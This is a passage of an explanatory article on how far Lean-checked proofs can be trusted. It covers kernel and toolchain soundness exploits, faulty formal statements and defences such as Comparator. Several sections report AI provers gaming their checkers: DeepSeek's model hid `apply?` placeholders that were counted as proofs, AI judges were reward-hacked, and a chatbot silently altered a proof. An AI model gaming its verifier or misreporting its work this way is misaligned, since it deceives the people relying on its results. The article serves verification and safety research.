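When native_decide runs a calculation as compiled code, Lean records the result as an axiom. The result is correct only if the compiled code computes the same function as the kernel's definition. Lean lets programmers attach a faster replacement to a definition without proving that the two agree. Voss says there are hundreds of replacements and links to outside code throughout Lean, and he thinks it very unlikely that all of them are correct. Lean doesn't track these replacements and links the way it tracks axioms.

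Trail of Bits found a faulty one in September 2026, for the function that cuts pieces out of text. Someone who asks for a one-byte piece at an astronomically large position, far beyond the end of the text, should get an empty text, and that is what the definition returns. The compiled version returned the whole original text instead. This produced a contradiction in three steps:

1. Ordinary evaluation proves that the piece is empty.
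2. Compiled evaluation proves that the same piece contains the words "a truly marvelous proof".
3. An empty text therefore equals a non-empty one, and Fermat's Last Theorem follows, as does everything else.

The bug affected every stable version of Lean up to 4.33.1. About 90 minutes after the report, a developer proposed a fix for the part that involved unsafe memory access, and Lean's developers adopted it within about three hours. Making the definition and the compiled code agree took five days.

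Trail of Bits stresses that this was not a kernel bug. The kernel accepted the compiled result as an axiom, and `#print axioms` listed that axiom next to the three standard ones. A reader who allows only the standard three would have rejected the proof. This check is less useful for projects that rely on `native_decide` for long calculations, like the first proof about multiplying 3-by-3 matrices, because their readers expect such axioms and would have to inspect the code behind each one.

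### Code that runs next to the kernel

Metaprograms run in the same process as the kernel and share its memory. *SafeVerify-passing kernel soundness exploit* (James Hanson, January 4, 2026) shows how much this matters by presenting a three-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that depends on only one axiom, propositional extensionality.

Hanson's metaprogram built an object that Lean treated as a natural number, although its value in memory was negative. The kernel's fast arithmetic does not check for such objects. When the kernel compared this one with a certain large number, it found that the object was neither greater than that number nor less than or equal to it. One of the two must hold for any natural number, so Hanson had a contradiction.

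Two popular safeguards, lean4checker and SafeVerify, accepted the proof. Lean4checker runs the kernel again on Lean's compiled files. SafeVerify, written by a user who goes by GasStationManager, judges submitted proofs. Hanson thought the trick could have worked on TheoremMarketplace, a website that offers bounties for proofs. The site's creator, Vadim Fomin, had used only play money because he wasn't confident that the site was robust.

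Comparator rejected the proof because it checks the exported text, not the compiled file. The export turned the malformed object into 4294967296, an ordinary natural number, and the proof no longer worked with that number.

Hanson wasn't sure whether to call this a soundness bug. GasStationManager thought that if the kernel is going to do its own fast arithmetic, the developers should make that arithmetic robust. Henrik Böving, who works on Comparator, called the numbers a distraction. The kernel also relies on other properties of the objects it receives. For instance, each expression carries a hash code, a short number computed from its contents, which the kernel uses when comparing expressions. Böving was almost willing to bet that someone could build an expression with a false hash code that would mislead the kernel. He argued that no program can check every piece of its own memory before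 using it.

Böving thinks the kernel can reasonably assume that all its objects come from the constructors of safe Lean code. He describes everyday Lean as a fast path that takes shortcuts to save well-meaning users time, and he says people who face an adversary should use an external checker. He suspects that similar tricks would work on Rocq, whose kernel makes the same assumption about OCaml objects.

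His rule separates Hanson's trick from the kernel bugs of summer 2026. Hanson used a number that safe Lean code could never have built. Patrick Hulin also needed a metaprogram, but his declaration was an ordinary Lean expression with a leftover variable, and the kernel should have rejected it.

Böving has the better argument about where to put the check, because writing a proof out as text removes all malformed objects at once. Checking every object inside the kernel might slow Lean down for everyone, as Hanson suspected. But writing proofs out as text doesn't protect users who only look at the checkmarks in their editor.

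SafeVerify's author released a fix five and a half hours after Hanson's post. The tool already had a check meant to reject definitions marked as unsafe, but the check ran only after the tool had rerun the kernel, a step that dropped those definitions. The fix moves the check before that step.

### Precompiled files

When Lean finishes a file, it saves the declarations in compiled form, so other files can import them without checking the proofs again. Otherwise, anyone who used Mathlib would have to wait for Lean to check the whole library.

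With this shortcut, Lean trusts whatever the compiled file contains. An attacker who writes or edits such a file can add a theorem that no kernel has checked. lean4checker catches this simple form of cheating.

But lean4checker first has to load the file. Lean copies a compiled file more or less directly into memory and follows the addresses in it. Böving compares this to giving attackers half of what they need to take over an ordinary program. Hanson's malformed number got past lean4checker and SafeVerify because compiled files preserve such objects exactly. Böving expected that attackers could also make expressions point to memory they should not reach. He suspected the only reason nobody had done so was that few Lean users had both the skill and the motivation.

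Böving does not regard such attacks as kernel bugs, and his only consistent defence is never to load an untrusted compiled file into the process that checks the proof. In Comparator, a separate program loads the file and writes out the text. If the file corrupts that program, it can at worst produce a wrong text, which the kernel then checks like any other.

### Runtime, compiler and hardware

Every check also depends on software below the kernel. Kiran Gopinathan found an error in that software in April 2026 while testing lean-zip, a compression library that ten AI agents had written and verified. One of its main theorems is that compressing and then decompressing any data smaller than a gigabyte returns the original. Gopinathan removed all the theorems and documentation before giving the code to a Claude agent, because he feared the agent would give up early if it knew the code was verified.

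The agent ran 16 testing programs in parallel for about 19 hours, completing more than 105 million runs. They found no memory errors in the library's verified code, but they did find one in the Lean runtime's function for allocating memory. To store n bytes, the function reserved n + 24 without checking that the sum fit in a 64-bit number. If n was close to the maximum, the sum wrapped around, so the runtime reserved only about 23 bytes and the calling program wrote far more data than fit. The bug affected every version of Lean 4 up to that point, and a fix was pending when kirancodes.me published the result.

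This bug was outside the kernel, and Gopinathan did not report a way to use it to prove False. But the kernel runs on the same runtime, and the reference-count bug that Lean's developers fixed in August did lead to a proof of False.

The agent also crashed lean-zip with a tiny archive whose header listed an enormous size. No theorems covered the part of the library that reads archive headers. Gopinathan compares this to a 2011 study of C compilers, which found no bugs in the verified passes of CompCert but found some in its unverified front end.

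Other layers have failed too, including Intel's Pentium chip and the outdated big-number library in Lean's Linux releases. Voss recalls a case in which a C compiler removed an infinite loop from a Lean program and made the program behave unpredictably.

Users can protect themselves by changing one layer at a time, for example by running a checker written in Rust or using a different computer. Memory errors are harder to notice because a program can keep running and return a wrong answer. Since version 4.35.0, Lean has therefore included a build of the official kernel with a hardened memory allocator. This build is meant to stop with an error when memory is corrupted.

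### Checking a stranger's proof

On social media, people often encourage outsiders to show that their proofs are correct by writing them in Lean. Rute (2025), who used to be a mathematician, warned that anyone who gives this advice also has to explain how to check the result. For a proof from an untrusted source, the steps are:

1. **Obtain a trusted copy of the statement.** Someone other than the proof's author should write the theorem in Lean, with "sorry" in place of the proof. Whether this statement means what its readers think is a separate problem.
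2. **Build the submission in a sandbox.** A Lean file can run any code while Lean processes it. When Anthropic sent Kevin Buzzard its proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, he put the code in a sandbox because, as Xena explains, AI-generated code could in theory delete all his files.
3. **Export the proof.** From here on, only the exported text counts. Messages that Lean printed during the build prove nothing, because the submitted code could have produced them.
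4. **Compare the statement and the axioms.** Comparator checks that the submitted theorem matches the trusted copy, including the definitions it uses, and that the proof depends only on axioms the user has allowed.
5. **Recheck the export with several kernels.** All of them should be up to date, as the Collatz file showed.
6. **Treat any disagreement as an alarm.** Someone has to find out whether the kernel that rejected the proof found an error, ran out of memory or lacks a feature the proof needs. De Moura asks users to report disagreements to Lean's developers.

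Rute gives an example of why step 4 is necessary. A submission can locally redefine the plus sign to mean multiplication and then prove that 1 + 0 = 0. The proof is correct, since 1 × 0 is 0. Lean builds the file, lean4checker accepts it, and the list of axioms looks normal. Lean even prints the theorem as 1 + 0 = 0. Comparing the submission with a trusted copy reveals the redefinition, because the plus sign in the trusted copy still means addition.

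For step 2, Voss recommends using two machines in extreme cases, one to run the submitted code and produce the proof, and the other only to check it. If one machine did both, a malicious file could alter the installed copy of Lean so that it accepts certain proofs from then on, perhaps with the change disguised as a repair.

### What the tools do and leave open

In May 2025, Rute proposed that Lean adopt an official tool for comparing a proof with a trusted statement. He wanted the developers to treat any failure of this tool as seriously as a kernel bug. SafeVerify and a program Rob Lewis had written for grading students already did much of what he proposed. Comparator has since become the official tool, and "lake check" followed in October 2026.

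| Tool | What it reads | Kernels | Compares with a trusted statement? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeVerify | Compiled files | Official kernel | Yes |
| Comparator | Exported text | Official kernel, optionally nanoda | Yes |
| lake check --paranoid | Exported proof | Official kernel, its hardened build, nanoda, lean4lean, con-leche, con-ron | De Moura mentions no such step |

SafeVerify can catch a changed statement or an extra axiom. Its January fix closed Hanson's route, but the tool still loads compiled files, so Böving's broader objection applies to it.

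Comparator avoids that problem and also runs the submitted code in a sandbox that blocks all network access and limits which files the code may read or write. In January, Böving still considered these limits rough. He was concerned that the code could write to the part of the file system that represents the computer's devices. He also wanted to run the kernel in a separate process, but Lean's memory management made this difficult. Comparator can't make up for a bug in the kernel it uses, such as the one behind the Collatz file.

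The `lake check` command exports a whole project and rechecks it in a sandbox, by default with only the official kernel. The `--inadvisably-no-sandbox` option turns the sandbox off, and `--paranoid` adds all the other kernels in the table. This is the easiest way to carry out step 5, but a user who wants to know whether a stranger has proved a particular theorem still needs Comparator or a careful comparison by hand.

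Size is a problem for every tool that uses export files. De Moura mentions a repository with more than 50 million lines of Lean code, about 20 times as many as Mathlib, and proposals for libraries of over a billion lines. He concedes that the current approach does not scale that far. His team wants a binary export format and checkers that recheck only what has changed. A program that reads a binary format must validate every entry, or reading it will carry the same dangers as reading compiled files. A checker that skips unchanged parts must verify that nobody has edited them or its record of earlier checks.

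Full rechecking is also too slow for some uses. Chris Bailey, nanoda's author, considers it suitable for prominent results but not for training an AI model, which requires checking huge numbers of attempts. He expects AI companies to choose their own compromise between speed and certainty.

Vlad Tsyrklevich, another Lean user, objected that all these tools guard against false theorems, whereas he was more worried about the security of his own computer. Reading a Lean proof properly requires opening it in an editor, which runs the proof's code. An attacker could use this to take over the computer of someone who reviews contributions to Mathlib, and then reach everyone who trusts that reviewer. Böving agreed that editors may need a sandbox in the long run, but said that building one for every operating system would take much more work.

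### Hales's assessment

Thomas Hales proved the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres, and then led the project to formalize his proof. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, an October 2026 guest post on Terence Tao's blog, Hales (2026) writes that he most values mathematics for its consistency and its reliability in support of science and civilization.

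Hales tries to reassure mathematicians who are used to set theory and distrust Lean's type theory. He cites a 1997 paper in which Benjamin Werner translated standard set theory into a type theory like Lean's, and a version of that type theory back into set theory with inaccessible cardinals added. If that version contained a contradiction, so would the extended set theory. This is indirect evidence that Lean's logic is consistent, since Lean's logic differs in some details from the one Werner translated. Mario Carneiro's model covers Lean's own rules.

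The growing role of AI worries Hales more. Formalizing the Kepler conjecture took about 20 years of human work and produced some 500,000 lines, while Anthropic's far longer proof of Fermat's Last Theorem took 11 days. AI systems now also help inspect and repair the checkers. According to Huxiu's *陶哲轩在“害怕”什么？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the post, Hales asks how anyone can prove that an AI system which scanned Lean's kernel left no hidden flaw or back door.

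A back door in a repair would have to get past the people who review changes to the kernel. Even then, it would affect only the official kernel unless someone added a matching flaw to the other checkers. A bug that a model found but did not report is harder to rule out, because reviewers see only the bugs it reports.

Con-leche's consistency proof is the best answer so far, although Claude wrote the proof too. A sceptic could check it with a kernel that predates AI work on kernels, but that kernel would still have the bugs that AI has since helped to find.

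## Can a correctly checked proof establish the wrong thing?

A kernel cannot check that a formal statement means what its readers think it means. A proof can therefore pass every available checker and still prove something other than the claimed theorem.

Pollack (1997), in *How to Believe a Machine-Checked Proof*, divides the problem into two questions. "Is it a theorem?" is a formal question that a small checker can answer. "What theorem is it?" is informal, so a person has to answer it. That person doesn't need to read the whole proof, only the formal statement, its assumptions, and every definition it depends on, directly or indirectly. Pollack thought this was no harder than working out what a theorem in an ordinary paper claims.

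### Three ways to state the wrong theorem

A definition may differ from the usual one. Xena gives this Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem:

```
∀ a b c n : ℕ, n ≥ 3 → a^n + b^n ≠ c^n
```

Suppose someone states Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean as the claim that aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ for all natural numbers a, b, c and all n > 2. This statement is false because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. A sound kernel will therefore never accept a proof of it. But Lean would accept a short proof of its negation, which someone could present as a disproof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

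A statement may also contain a hypothesis that can never hold. For example, "if n is a natural number and n < 0, then n is prime" is true and easy to prove because no such n exists. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) describes a real case from CombiBench, a set of combinatorics problems for testing AI provers. One formal problem assumed that no number below N was a period of W. Lean's simplifier could prove the opposite, so the hypotheses contradicted each other and the conclusion followed without any combinatorics.

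The third source of trouble is convention. Lean's functions must return a value for every input, even where mathematicians would call the result undefined. On natural numbers, 2 − 3 is 0, because subtraction stops at zero, and 3/2 is 1, because division drops the remainder. In January 2026 this affected a project on the prime number theorem. In *A small cautionary tale with autoformalization*, Tao (2026) reports that the AI system AlphaProof very quickly proved an inequality in which Lean had evaluated n^(3/2) as n^1. GitHub's Copilot had written the formal statement, and Tao thought he had probably not reviewed it carefully enough.

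Karazoupis (2026), in *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, used the subtraction rule on purpose. The Goldbach conjecture implies that every even number n from 6 upwards is the sum of two odd primes p and q. He replaced the equation with one that looks equivalent:

```
intended:    p + q = n
submitted:   (p + q) - n = 0
```

With ordinary subtraction, the two lines are equivalent. With Lean's, the second holds whenever p + q is at most n, so the primes 3 and 3 work for every n from 6 up. For n = 20, Lean computes 6 − 20 = 0, so the second line holds.

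Karazoupis submitted the proof to the online version of Comparator, and all six kernel checks accepted it. He then tested the same pair of primes with exact arithmetic on 999,998 even numbers, and it gave the right sum only for 6. A seventh kernel would not have caught the problem, because the submitted statement is true. Comparing the statement with a trusted copy did not catch it either, because the copy contained the same formula.

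Tao notes that someone would eventually have noticed the faulty inequality when trying to use it in a later step. No later step uses the final theorem, so only a reader can catch a mistake in its statement.

### Misleading displays

Readers also depend on how a prover displays its theorems. The kernel works on a tree of symbols, and other code turns that tree into text. Pollack complained that people who discussed LCF-style provers often treated the kernel as the only critical part and overlooked this step.

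Wiedijk (2012) named the problem after Pollack in *Pollack-inconsistency*. A prover is Pollack-consistent if it can correctly read back the formulas it has printed, as Kubota explains on the Isabelle mailing list. Wiedijk examined HOL Light, Isabelle and other systems for such failures.

Suppose a prover does not display types. HOL has a type with exactly one element, and for that type it is a theorem that x = y for all x and y. Displayed without the type, this looks like a theorem that any two things are equal. If you type the displayed text back in, the prover parses it as a statement about an arbitrary type, which is a different formula and has no proof. The prover is therefore Pollack-inconsistent, even though its kernel checked the original proof correctly.

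A system can pass this test and still display formulas misleadingly. Mark Adams, who designed HOL Zero with these problems in mind, replied to Kubota that a system could print "true" as "false" and vice versa, then reverse the swap when reading the text back. It would recover every formula correctly, but the printed text would mislead every reader.

### The right theorem by another route

People often confuse two questions about a formalized result:

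- Does the formal statement match the intended theorem? If not, the theorem may still be unproved.
- Does the formal proof follow the written proof? If not, the theorem still holds, but the written proof may contain errors that Lean never saw.

A dispute about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, concerned the second question. On September 8, 2026, OpenAI announced a proof that solutions of these equations can "blow up", with the fluid's speed becoming infinite at some point. It published a written paper and a Lean proof. According to OpenAI's *NavierStokesAndEuler*, the two Lean theorems state that, for every positive viscosity, there are smooth starting conditions and forces for which no smooth solution exists for all time. One theorem covers all of space and also requires the energy to stay bounded, while the other covers a periodic version.

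Scientific American wrote that certification in Lean "all but guarantees" the proof's correctness. That is a fair description of the Lean proof, but readers could easily assume it also applies to the written proof.

Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, argue that a successful Lean check can't replace peer review of the written proof, because the Lean proof doesn't follow it. They accept that the Lean code shows the theorem to be correct, and they don't claim that the written proof is wrong.

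They illustrate the problem with the polynomial p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1, which is never negative for x ≥ −1. They gave OpenAI's chatbot a faulty proof based on the factorization (x − 1)(x + 1)² and asked for a Lean version. The chatbot used the correct factorization, (x − 1)²(x + 1), without mentioning the change, and Lean accepted the result. A user who saw only that Lean had accepted the proof might conclude that the original argument was sound.

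In the Navier–Stokes work, Bastounis and colleagues document two differences:

- The paper bounds the solution of an auxiliary equation using four more derivatives of the input than of the output. The corresponding Lean theorem needs five, so it is weaker.
- The paper bounds a term involving the fluid's pressure with the help of a theorem from the literature. The Lean proof avoids that theorem, takes a different route and arrives at a different bound.

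Neither difference is evidence of an error. The functions in the first example are smooth, so they always have a fifth derivative, and Lean has checked that the weaker bound is enough for the formal proof. The paper's stronger bound also looks right. The argument for it depends on the sum of 1/(1 + |k|)³ over all points k of a two-dimensional grid being finite, which it is.

Bastounis and colleagues are still right about their main point, because Lean did not check these two written arguments. But they go too far when they write that we learn nothing about a written proof from the correctness of the formal one. The Lean proof rules out the worst possibility, that the paper's conclusion is false. It also confirms any of the paper's lemmas that match its own.

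### Is faithful translation impossible?

Bastounis and colleagues also make a much broader claim, that faithful translation by AI is "harder than any computational problem". Their argument starts from an imaginary textbook:

1. The book picks a polynomial p with integer coefficients and defines n as the smallest natural number for which p(n, x₁, …, x_k) = 0 has no solution in natural numbers.
2. It sets r = 1/(n + 1) and remarks that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1.
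3. The algebra is trivial, but the remark makes sense only if such an n exists.
4. With nine or more unknowns x₁, …, x_k, no algorithm can decide for every polynomial whether it does. This remains true even for an algorithm that can look up whether any ordinary program halts.

Longer chains of "for all" and "there is" in the definition make the question harder still, without limit. It follows that no program can take every such text and always either translate it faithfully or correctly report that it has no faithful translation. ("Any computational problem" here means any problem that an algorithm can solve by taking a fixed number of limits, one inside another.)

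The theorem is much narrower than the slogan. It does not apply to a translator that may answer "I don't know", and Bastounis and colleagues promise further articles on building trustworthy translators. A translator could also write "suppose such an n exists" into the formal statement and ask the author to prove it. A careful human would do the same, and humans have no general method for deciding these questions either. In an ordinary paper, the author normally proves that an object exists before using it, so the translator only has to translate that proof. People have built useful provers despite Turing's theorem that no program can decide provability, and this theorem does not rule out useful translators either.

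The example does show a practical danger. If p is x₁ + x₂ − n, every n has the solution x₁ = n, x₂ = 0, so the textbook's n does not exist. But Mathlib's function for the smallest element of a set of natural numbers returns 0 when the set is empty. Lean therefore takes n to be 0 and r to be 1, and accepts the equation. An AI system that revises its translation until Lean accepts it would get no sign of the error.

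### How often do statements go wrong?

When Kevin Buzzard tests AI-generated Lean code, he first checks whether its statement matches the theorem in the paper, then whether the code compiles. In November he applied the first test to OpenAI's October release of 722 manuscripts. Of the 290 theorems that came with Lean code, about 38 (13%) had code that did not state the paper's main theorem.

OpenAI had never said that it did. Buzzard's impression is that the company published some formalizations before they were finished. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only the paper's Corollary 5.4. The paper therefore came with Lean code but had not been fully checked in Lean.

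Reviewers of other collections have counted different kinds of error:

| Collection | Size | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FormalMath | 5,560 problems | 141 certified defects |
| ProofNet, original | 371 problems | 5 certified defects |
| ProofNet, corrected by people | 371 problems | 1 certified defect |
| One textbook translated by Meta's AI | 56% of statements formalized, according to Meta | One reviewer found none without a fatal error |

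The first three rows come from Ammanamanchi and colleagues, who ran automatic checks on five collections of test problems and their variants. A certified defect is one for which the program also produced a machine-checkable proof that the statement is unprovable or empty. They found 398 certified defects among 4,833 warnings, but some problems are counted several times because the variants overlap. The checks miss most errors of meaning, such as a forgotten condition, so the number of faulty statements is probably higher.

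The last row concerns one of the 26 textbooks Meta said it had translated into Lean in a spring 2026 announcement. Bastounis and colleagues quote the reviewer, Jack McCarthy. Meta's system had checked its translations for faithfulness mainly by asking other AI models.

None of these figures gives a general rate of mistranslation, but they show that someone still needs to check that a formal statement matches its intended meaning, even when it compiles and has an accepted proof.

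### What helps

The simplest remedy is to keep statements short. Fermat's Last Theorem fits on one line, but a proposed Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, a problem in geometry, relies on over 10,000 lines of definitions that are not in Mathlib. Pollack's view that reading a formal statement is no harder than reading an ordinary one holds for Fermat's Last Theorem but hardly for the Hodge conjecture.

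A well-known conjecture is also easier to deal with than an arbitrary lemma in a preprint, as the mathematician Timothy Chow pointed out in the discussion that *Standards for Lean proofs of unsolved problems* (Rute, 2025) started. Many people can vet one agreed version of the Riemann hypothesis, but a referee may be the only person who ever compares a lemma with its Lean version.

Long statements become shorter if their definitions are already in a library that experts have reviewed. Google DeepMind's collection of formal conjectures had over 4,000 lines of its own supporting code in December 2025, and Joseph Myers wanted the generally useful definitions moved into Mathlib. Expert review takes time, and in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) are deeply concerned about calls to formalize everything as quickly as possible. They warn that a poorly done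 effort would probably cause lasting damage.

Another option is to have several people formalize the same statement independently and then prove in Lean that their versions are equivalent. If one person forgets that 0 is a natural number, the equivalence proof will fail. But it can still succeed if they all misunderstand the statement in the same way, just as a bad proof can pass two checkers that share a bug.

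Authors can also prove sanity lemmas, which are small facts that should hold if a definition is right. A lemma stating that 3 and 3 do not satisfy the Goldbach condition for 20 would have exposed the error in Karazoupis's formula. If a hypothesis looks suspicious, the author can prove that at least one example satisfies it. AI models can help find statements that need checking. In a test by Ammanamanchi and colleagues, GPT-5.2 caught 91% of the known errors, but only 24% of its warnings were correct.

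Proving a difficult theorem can provide evidence that its definitions are correct. The company Axiom recently announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists all the basic building blocks of finite groups. Its statement relies on about 5,600 lines of AI-generated definitions, and Buzzard has met nobody who claims to have checked those for the sporadic groups, the 26 exceptional cases. He considers the proof by far the strongest evidence that the statement is right. If a definition described the wrong group, the list would probably lack a real one, and the theorem would be false. This argument does not cover a definition that is too broad. If one entry on the list matched every group, the theorem would be true and very easy to prove.

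## Do AI provers exploit their checkers instead of proving the theorem?

At least one AI prover has exploited its checker. In 2025, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek learned to hide a placeholder in its proofs, and DeepSeek's checking software counted those proofs as correct. The model bypassed Lean's kernel without exploiting a flaw in it. There seems to be no public example of an AI prover exploiting a kernel bug unless someone had asked it to look for one.

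### Why search changes the odds

AI provers usually learn by reinforcement learning, in which a program samples many attempts, runs a checker on them and adjusts the model to make accepted attempts more likely. The program makes this adjustment even when the checker accepts an invalid proof, whereas a mathematician who sees Lean accept obvious nonsense will suspect a bug and report it.

Suppose that each attempt at a theorem has probability h of being a real proof and probability e of being an exploit, which the checker wrongly accepts. If the attempts are independent, the first accepted result is an exploit with probability e/(e + h). The table uses invented numbers, with e = 10⁻⁸ throughout:

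| Theorem | h | Chance that the first accepted result is an exploit |
|---|---|---|
| Hard | 10⁻⁶ | About 1% |
| Extremely hard | 10⁻¹⁰ | About 99% |
| False | 0 | 100% |

The checker is equally reliable in all three rows, so the harder a theorem is for the prover, the less you can trust an accepted proof. Getting the risk for the extremely hard theorem back down to 1% would require reducing e to 10⁻¹², for example by adding checkers that don't share the first one's bugs.

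The chance of hitting an exploit also grows with the number of attempts. If each attempt at a false statement independently has a 1 in 100 million chance of hitting one, a person who makes a thousand attempts has a 1 in 100,000 chance overall, while a program that makes 100 million attempts has a 63% chance.

Training can also increase e. A real proof mostly helps with similar theorems, but some exploits work for any statement, so a model can earn rewards for the same exploit on every problem. The model must first find the exploit by chance, before training can reinforce it. DeepSeek trained its prover in rounds of 8,192 attempts, 32 for each of 256 problems. An exploit with a probability of 10⁻⁸ per attempt would turn up about once in 12,000 such rounds. One that needs only a single common tactic would turn up much sooner.

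### DeepSeek's false proofs

DeepSeek-Prover-V2 came out in April 2025 in two sizes, with 7 billion and 671 billion parameters. The smaller model solved 13 problems that the larger one missed in PutnamBench, a set of university competition problems. The smaller model often rewrote ordinary numbers as cardinals, which measure the sizes of sets, including infinite ones, and DeepSeek presented this as a skill the model had discovered.

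One of these problems concerns an n-by-n table of 1s and −1s whose rows are orthogonal, meaning that any two rows agree in exactly half their places. If a of the rows and b of the columns meet only in 1s, you have to prove that ab ≤ n. The model's proof had three steps:

1. Rewrite ab as a cardinal.
2. Use the tactic `apply?` to show that this cardinal is at most n.
3. Turn the result back into a statement about ordinary numbers.

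Step 2 is the whole problem, and the proof never uses the orthogonality of the rows. `apply?` is meant for interactive use. It suggests library results that might help, and if none finishes the proof, it fills the gap with a placeholder, as `sorry` does.

Lean normally warns users about placeholders. But as Ammanamanchi and colleagues explain, the cardinals caused a mismatch in universe levels, and Lean 4.9.0 then dropped the theorem before issuing the warning or sending the proof to the kernel. DeepSeek's software did not check afterwards that the theorem existed. Lean's developers fixed the bug in version 4.20.0.

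In the discussion that Jiang (2025) started in *DeepSeek-Prover V2*, the user Wang Jingting pointed out within 20 hours that the two Putnam proofs in DeepSeek's paper contained nothing substantial except `apply?`. Other users found a third false proof among the model's solutions to miniF2F, a set of school competition problems. Rute (2025), in *DeepSeek-Prover V2 TODO List*, estimated that correcting it would change the miniF2F score by less than one percentage point. The effect on PutnamBench was potentially larger. *LeanTree* (2025) suggests that the smaller model may have beaten the larger one on some problems because only the smaller one had learned the trick.

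Rute at first called this a soundness bug, but Patrick Massot, another Lean user, objected that the term applies to the kernel, which had never accepted these proofs. Massot was right, and Rute withdrew the term. Massot put most of the blame on DeepSeek for not checking that the kernel had accepted the proofs. The distinction made no difference to training, however, because the model earned its reward either way.

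The model may not have intended to cheat. Thomas Zhu, who helped investigate the proofs, said the model only had to write `apply?` once to discover that it worked. Rute thought the model might have treated `apply?` as a legitimate step, but he had not seen the reasoning that led to the false proofs.

### More attempts, more false proofs

Vamshi and Yang (2026), in *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving*, measured how often the smaller DeepSeek model still did this. They ran it on 659 PutnamBench problems in Lean 4.15.0 and accepted proofs that compiled without a visible "sorry". Then they used Lean to list the axioms behind each accepted proof, and removed the proofs that depended on a placeholder.

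| Method | Attempts per problem | Accepted | Left after the audit | False |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent attempts | 32 | 13 | 9 | 4 |
| Independent attempts | 128 | 18 | 10 | 8 |
| Tree search | 32 | 27 | 16 | 11 |
| Tree search | 128 | 44 | 25 | 19 |

With independent attempts, quadrupling the computing budget produced accepted proofs for five more problems, but only one of those proofs survived the audit.

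Tree search concentrates on proof plans that have already scored well, and a false acceptance raises a plan's score. This could lead the search to repeat an exploit, but Vamshi and Yang do not claim that it did. Tree search also found more real proofs, and at 128 attempts the share of false proofs was almost the same for both methods (44% and 43%). Each row is a single run, so small differences mean little.

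The same audit found no hidden placeholders in successful proofs by two other provers, Goedel-Prover-V2 and Kimina-Prover. The DeepSeek model also did not succeed with the trick on two sets of physics problems. So e depends on the model and the subject as well as on the checker, and the simple formula leaves this out. The audit would also miss a proof that exploits a kernel bug, because such a proof can have a normal list of axioms, as the false disproof of the Collatz conjecture did.

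### How provers have cheated so far

People often use "cheating" for several different things, and most of the known cases do not involve the kernel.

| Route | Known case | What exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden placeholder | DeepSeek's smaller model | Looking up the theorem and its axioms |
| Contradictory axiom | Graph2Tac, an earlier prover that Rute worked on, used an axiom of False that its developers had not checked for | Listing the axioms |
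| Faulty statement | DeepSeek proved miniF2F problems with wrong formal statements | Reading the statement |
| Compiled evaluation | 11 of Kimina-Prover's miniF2F solutions used `native_decide` | Listing the axioms |
| Kernel bug | No public case without a request | Running another kernel |

Some cases in the table are not attempts to deceive. When a user gives a prover a faulty statement and the prover proves it, the prover has done what the user asked. One of the Kimina solutions used compiled evaluation only to count the elements of a small set, which is probably harmless.

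Experts disagree about how often AI systems attack Lean itself. De Moura wrote in March 2026 that AI companies' systems sometimes try to cheat by exploiting implementation bugs. Breitner wrote in December that he had not yet seen an AI agent try this unless someone explicitly asked it to, only "publicity stunts" that made an agent look sneaky.

The public record supports Breitner on kernels and de Moura on the software around them. Taken literally, Breitner's statement is hard to reconcile with the DeepSeek case, since nobody had asked the model to exploit Lean. But he was writing about kernel bugs, and he may not count a habit learned in training as an attempt. De Moura may also have heard of incidents that companies never published.

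### Evidence from other kinds of training

Experiments outside formal proof suggest that exact checkers are harder to exploit than AI judges. *From Accuracy to Robustness*, a 2025 study of mathematical reasoning, compared ways of marking a model's answers during training. It reports that when the marker was a small AI model trained for the job, its scores became unreliable after about 450 rounds. The model in training had learned to earn rewards with a single character, such as an opening brace, or with long stretches of gibberish. This problem did not occur with a marker that followed fixed rules.

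A checker with fixed rules can still be exploited if it tests for the wrong thing. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) trained models to find general rules, such as "trains carrying red cars go east". The models instead learned to list the answer for each train, which satisfied the checker. This is closer to exploiting a faulty specification than a faulty kernel.

Exploiting the checker is not inevitable, however. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes an attempt to induce such behavior deliberately, using about 750 coding problems and 26 types of exploit. This was harder than the researchers expected. Qwen models learned to cheat very slowly unless explicitly told to look for exploits, while OpenAI's GPT-OSS models learned more readily from examples. Ammanamanchi and colleagues predict that provers trained by reinforcement learning will exploit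 any loophole that increases their reward. That is a sensible assumption when designing a checker, but it overstates what these experiments found.

### A bet on whether people would notice

Max and Thomas's $256 bet, which they announced on the forum LessWrong in September 2026, is about whether people will detect flaws in AI-generated proofs. Max wins if, within a year, a flawed one passes Comparator and nobody discovers the flaw for at least 48 hours. The terms also require at least two experienced Lean programmers to spend time examining the proof and discussing it on Zulip, the Lean community's chat forum. The loser donates the money to a charity the winner chooses.

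Max argues that companies have an incentive to train models on formal proof, because it is the best source of tasks with automatically checkable answers, and that reinforcement learning keeps producing models that cheat. His security background makes him doubt that anyone can list every weakness in advance. He mentions Rowhammer, an attack that exploits the physics of memory chips to change data a program should not be able to access.

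Thomas expects cheating to leave visible traces. To change how Lean processes a file, a metaprogram has to call certain unusual functions, which reviewers can often find with a text search. A proof that exploits a kernel bug must also work as an exported file, which contains no code to run. Experts can load that file into a fresh copy of Lean and examine each declaration in different ways. Thomas thinks an exploit built to get past one program will usually look wrong in another.

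The known cases favor Thomas. DeepSeek's false proofs were exposed less than a day after people began discussing them. The Collatz file would not have won the bet either, since any reviewer could tell it was a cheat.

But both were short enough to read. Thomas himself worries about a small exploit inside an enormous proof, and he admits that he gave little thought to wrong statements. Max can win with a wrong statement alone, and wrong statements are far more common than kernel bugs. But a false proof that nobody exposes would not count for Max, so a win for Thomas would not show that no such proof exists.

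### Stricter checks and planted statements

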